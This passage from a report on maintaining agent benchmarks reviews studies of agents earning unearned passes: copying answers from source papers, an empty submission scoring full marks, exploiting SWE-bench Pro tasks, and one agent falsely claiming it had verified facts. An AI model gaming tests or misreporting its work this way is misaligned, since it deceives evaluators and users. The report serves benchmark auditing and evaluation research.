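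Two benchmarks accounted for most of the 431 positive runs. The positive rate was 67.0% on Frontier Science, where agents mostly copied from the papers behind the questions, 66.7% on AutoLab, and about 4% in all other runs combined. Five sets of runs had no positives. These figures do not measure how common the problem is across benchmarks, because five of the other sets consisted of runs already selected as suspicious.

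HackDetect probably undercounts copied answers on Frontier Science. Among 53 hand-labelled runs, it caught 29 of 38 copied answers and wrongly flagged 2 of 12 genuine ones.

Shao and colleagues also measured how much a shortcut inflated an agent's score by subtracting the score the agent earned without it. In five cases, the difference ranged from 0.45 to 1.00 on a scale of 0 to 1. The largest came from an empty submission that received full marks. A comparison was possible only in these cases, so they show how large the inflation can be but not its typical size.

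Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, tracked the problem across generations of models. They examined 3,810 passing runs from five benchmarks, in 29 combinations of model and benchmark. One judge model labelled each pass as legitimate or unearned, a second challenged the verdict, and a further model settled disagreements. An unearned pass counted as a violation only with evidence that the agent had deliberately exploited the test in a way that bore on its grade. The largest changes were on SWE-bench Pro, a set of programming tasks:

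| Model | Passed tasks compared | Violations | All unearned passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 49 | 24% | 24% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 49 | 73% | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36 | 11% | 11% |
| GPT-5.1 Codex | 104 | 2% | 30% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 104 | 68% | 70% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96 | 0% | 4% |

The rise and fall in violation rates may not reflect the models alone. Luo and colleagues used runs saved from earlier evaluations, which differed in what the agents could access. The latest models also passed fewer tasks, and the comparison excludes failed runs. This exclusion explains little of the drop, because Fable 5's violation rate was still 67% on the 36 tasks that Fable 5.1 passed. On the other four benchmarks, no model's violation rate exceeded 13%, so a high rate reflects the benchmark as much as the model.

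The automated judges also need to be tested on harder cases. Two of the researchers labelled 39 runs and agreed on 31. The judges matched their labels on all 31, but those were presumably the clearest cases.

Blocking the route one agent used does not always close a shortcut. In one of three repairs that Luo and colleagues followed, the recorded route no longer worked, but an agent in a fresh run found the same protected material elsewhere. After a second repair, no agent reached it. The researchers therefore recommend replaying the old run, then letting agents make new attempts at the repaired task and auditing any new passes. The new attempts also show whether agents can still pass the task legitimately. Another repaired task had only one legitimate pass, with three attempts per model.

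### What applies to hallucination tests

The violation rates do not apply to snapshots, because an agent in a live programming task can search files or websites for a solution, while a model given a snapshot produces one action and has no files or websites to search. The model can still pass undeservedly by refusing every request or by writing whatever the judge looks for. Matched controls catch blanket refusals, and judging cases with and without the written reasoning helps to catch answers written to satisfy the judge.

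Live hallucination tests are more exposed to answers available online. LexAgentHallu lets its general-purpose agents search the web, so an agent could find a model answer to a published exam question, copy the legal analysis and lower its error rate. Auditing only runs with errors would miss this copying, so the maintainers should also read a sample of runs without errors.

Exploiting a test is also different from hallucinating. An agent that copies a published fix and says so may be exploiting the test, but it has not made anything up. Conversely, Luo and colleagues describe an agent that had to find a work of art on a published list. The page it fetched contained only an introduction, but the agent stated that the work was number 17, added a gallery number and wrote "I've got everything verified now". It received full credit on the benchmark, MCP Atlas. Luo and colleagues call the pass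 unearned but not a violation, because nothing showed that the agent was trying to exploit a weakness in the scoring. In a hallucination test this is a failure, and a model with no violations could have many such failures.

Shao and colleagues recommend a new audit whenever the tasks, agents, scaffolds or scoring change. This also applies to hallucination benchmarks, where any change to the judge counts as a change in scoring.

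### Maintenance choices and their costs

| Choice | What it guards against | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Keep some cases hidden | Training on the test | Outsiders cannot check those cases for errors |
| Number and date each version | Comparing scores from different tests | Recalculating older scores |
| Rescore old runs when the judge changes | Mistaking a new judge for a better model | Storing every run and judging it again |
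| Add cases from new trajectories | Leaks, saturation and outdated situations | Expert time, and gaps where old models are no longer available |
| Publish trajectories and verdicts | Scoring errors and unearned passes that nobody notices | A greater risk of leaks |

Testing a hosted model exposes hidden cases to the company that runs it, so maintainers need either an agreement that the company will not keep them or a supply of replacements. Maintainers could reasonably publish enough cases for outsiders to examine the method, keep a hidden set of similar size, and publish part of the hidden set whenever new cases replace it, so that outsiders can check the retired cases for errors.

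A benchmark's version number has to cover the environment as well as the list of cases. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) proposes that benchmarks record the exact saved state of both. If a new version replaces 100 of 400 cases, the maintainers can still compare old and new models on the 300 that remain, and should publish that comparison beside the new overall score.

Changing the judge can make a model seem to improve when the model hasn't changed. If a model hallucinates in 10% of cases, a judge with a sensitivity of 0.79 and a specificity of 0.90 would report 17%, while a better judge with 0.95 for both would report 14%. Running the new judge on the old trajectories fixes this without running the agents again. It can still be expensive, since a benchmark like LexAgentHallu would have to repeat hundreds of thousands of judge calls.

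*Open-Endedness Bench* (Shi et al., 2026) sets a good example by releasing the record of every scored run, along with all requests to the judges and the judges' responses. Another team can replay the original scoring from these files or give the same records to a different judge.

New cases are harder to link to old results, because maintainers cannot run them on models that developers have withdrawn. Including a few open-weight models in every version helps, since maintainers can keep running them. New trajectories are still worth adding, because the repeated clicks in MIRAGE-Bench came from models that are now old. Current agents may rarely get into the same loops but fail in other ways.

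Publishing trajectories helps others find errors, but it also puts the cases online. Princeton encrypts its published trajectories so that programs collecting training data don't pick them up automatically. The decryption instructions are public, so encryption prevents accidental leaks but not deliberate ones. For each hidden case, maintainers could publish the verdicts straight away and the trajectories once they have retired the case.

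### Who maintains shared agent tests in 2026

Princeton's Holistic Agent Leaderboard is the closest thing to a common testing service for agents. It runs nine benchmarks with the same software, records costs and publishes complete traces from more than 26,000 runs. The nine include ScienceAgentBench, but none is a hallucination test. The project is open source, and anyone may contribute. The team has stopped adding new models to the leaderboard while it concentrates on measuring reliability. Foundations and Princeton fund the project, and OpenAI and Google have provided free use of their models for testing.

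Berkeley's AgentBeats takes a more open approach, described in *AgentBeats* (Liu, Tu and colleagues, 2026). Each benchmark becomes a "judge agent" that assigns tasks, scores the results and communicates with the agents under test through two public standards, A2A and MCP. According to AgentBeats' documentation, any agent that follows the standards can take part, whatever its internal design. A developer therefore adapts an agent once instead of once per benchmark. *Agentified Assessment of Logical Reasoning Agents* (2026) points out that the maintainers can also change the judge without breaking the agents that use it. Berkeley RDI announced over $1 million in prizes and resources for a five-month competition, which drew 298 judge agents and 467 agents to test.

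That adoption is impressive, but a shared connection does not make scores comparable, because two judge agents on AgentBeats can use different definitions of hallucination and different rubrics. Each judge agent still has to be checked separately against human judgments.

MLCommons, an industry association that runs widely used tests of computing speed, has the most detailed plan for long-term maintenance. *Agentic Product Maturity Ladder V0.1* (McGregor, Nathani and colleagues, 2025) proposes numbered releases, regular new data and test cases hidden from developers except for purposes such as debugging. For general-purpose agents, whole areas of work may stay secret. One planned level tests whether an agent refuses requests outside its job, such as asking an airline's booking agent for concert tickets, which resembles an unachievable goal. But MLCommons intends to build the tests for each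 level only after agents reach the previous one, and in December 2025 no task had moved beyond the initial research level. That order saves money, but it postpones tests of how agents handle uncertainty, even though companies already use agents that might fail them. *Workato co-builds the first MLPerf Enterprise Agentic Inference Benchmark* (Xu, 2026) reports that the agentic test MLCommons added in July 2026 measures efficiency.

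NIST, the US standards agency, mainly offers guidance. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments until March 2026 on draft voluntary practices for organisations. In August, NIST published another draft, which ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes as a method for organisations to build their own evaluations instead of relying on "one-size-fits-all tests". NIST also has a programme that tests models on data they have not seen, but PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that the programme will start with models that interpret images. A July guide from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, excludes agent evaluations and refers readers to NIST's draft and other work.

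A shared hallucination benchmark for agents would therefore need its own maintainer, though it could reuse much of the existing software and rules. AgentBeats could connect it to many agents, and the MLCommons rules for hidden cases and numbered releases would suit it well. Securing money and staff for several years would be harder, because research groups often move on once they have published a paper. AI companies could provide both, but they have an interest in the results. Employees of Google, Meta and Microsoft worked on the MLCommons proposal, for example. The maintainer should publish who pays for the benchmark, who can see the hidden cases and who decides whether a disputed case stays in.
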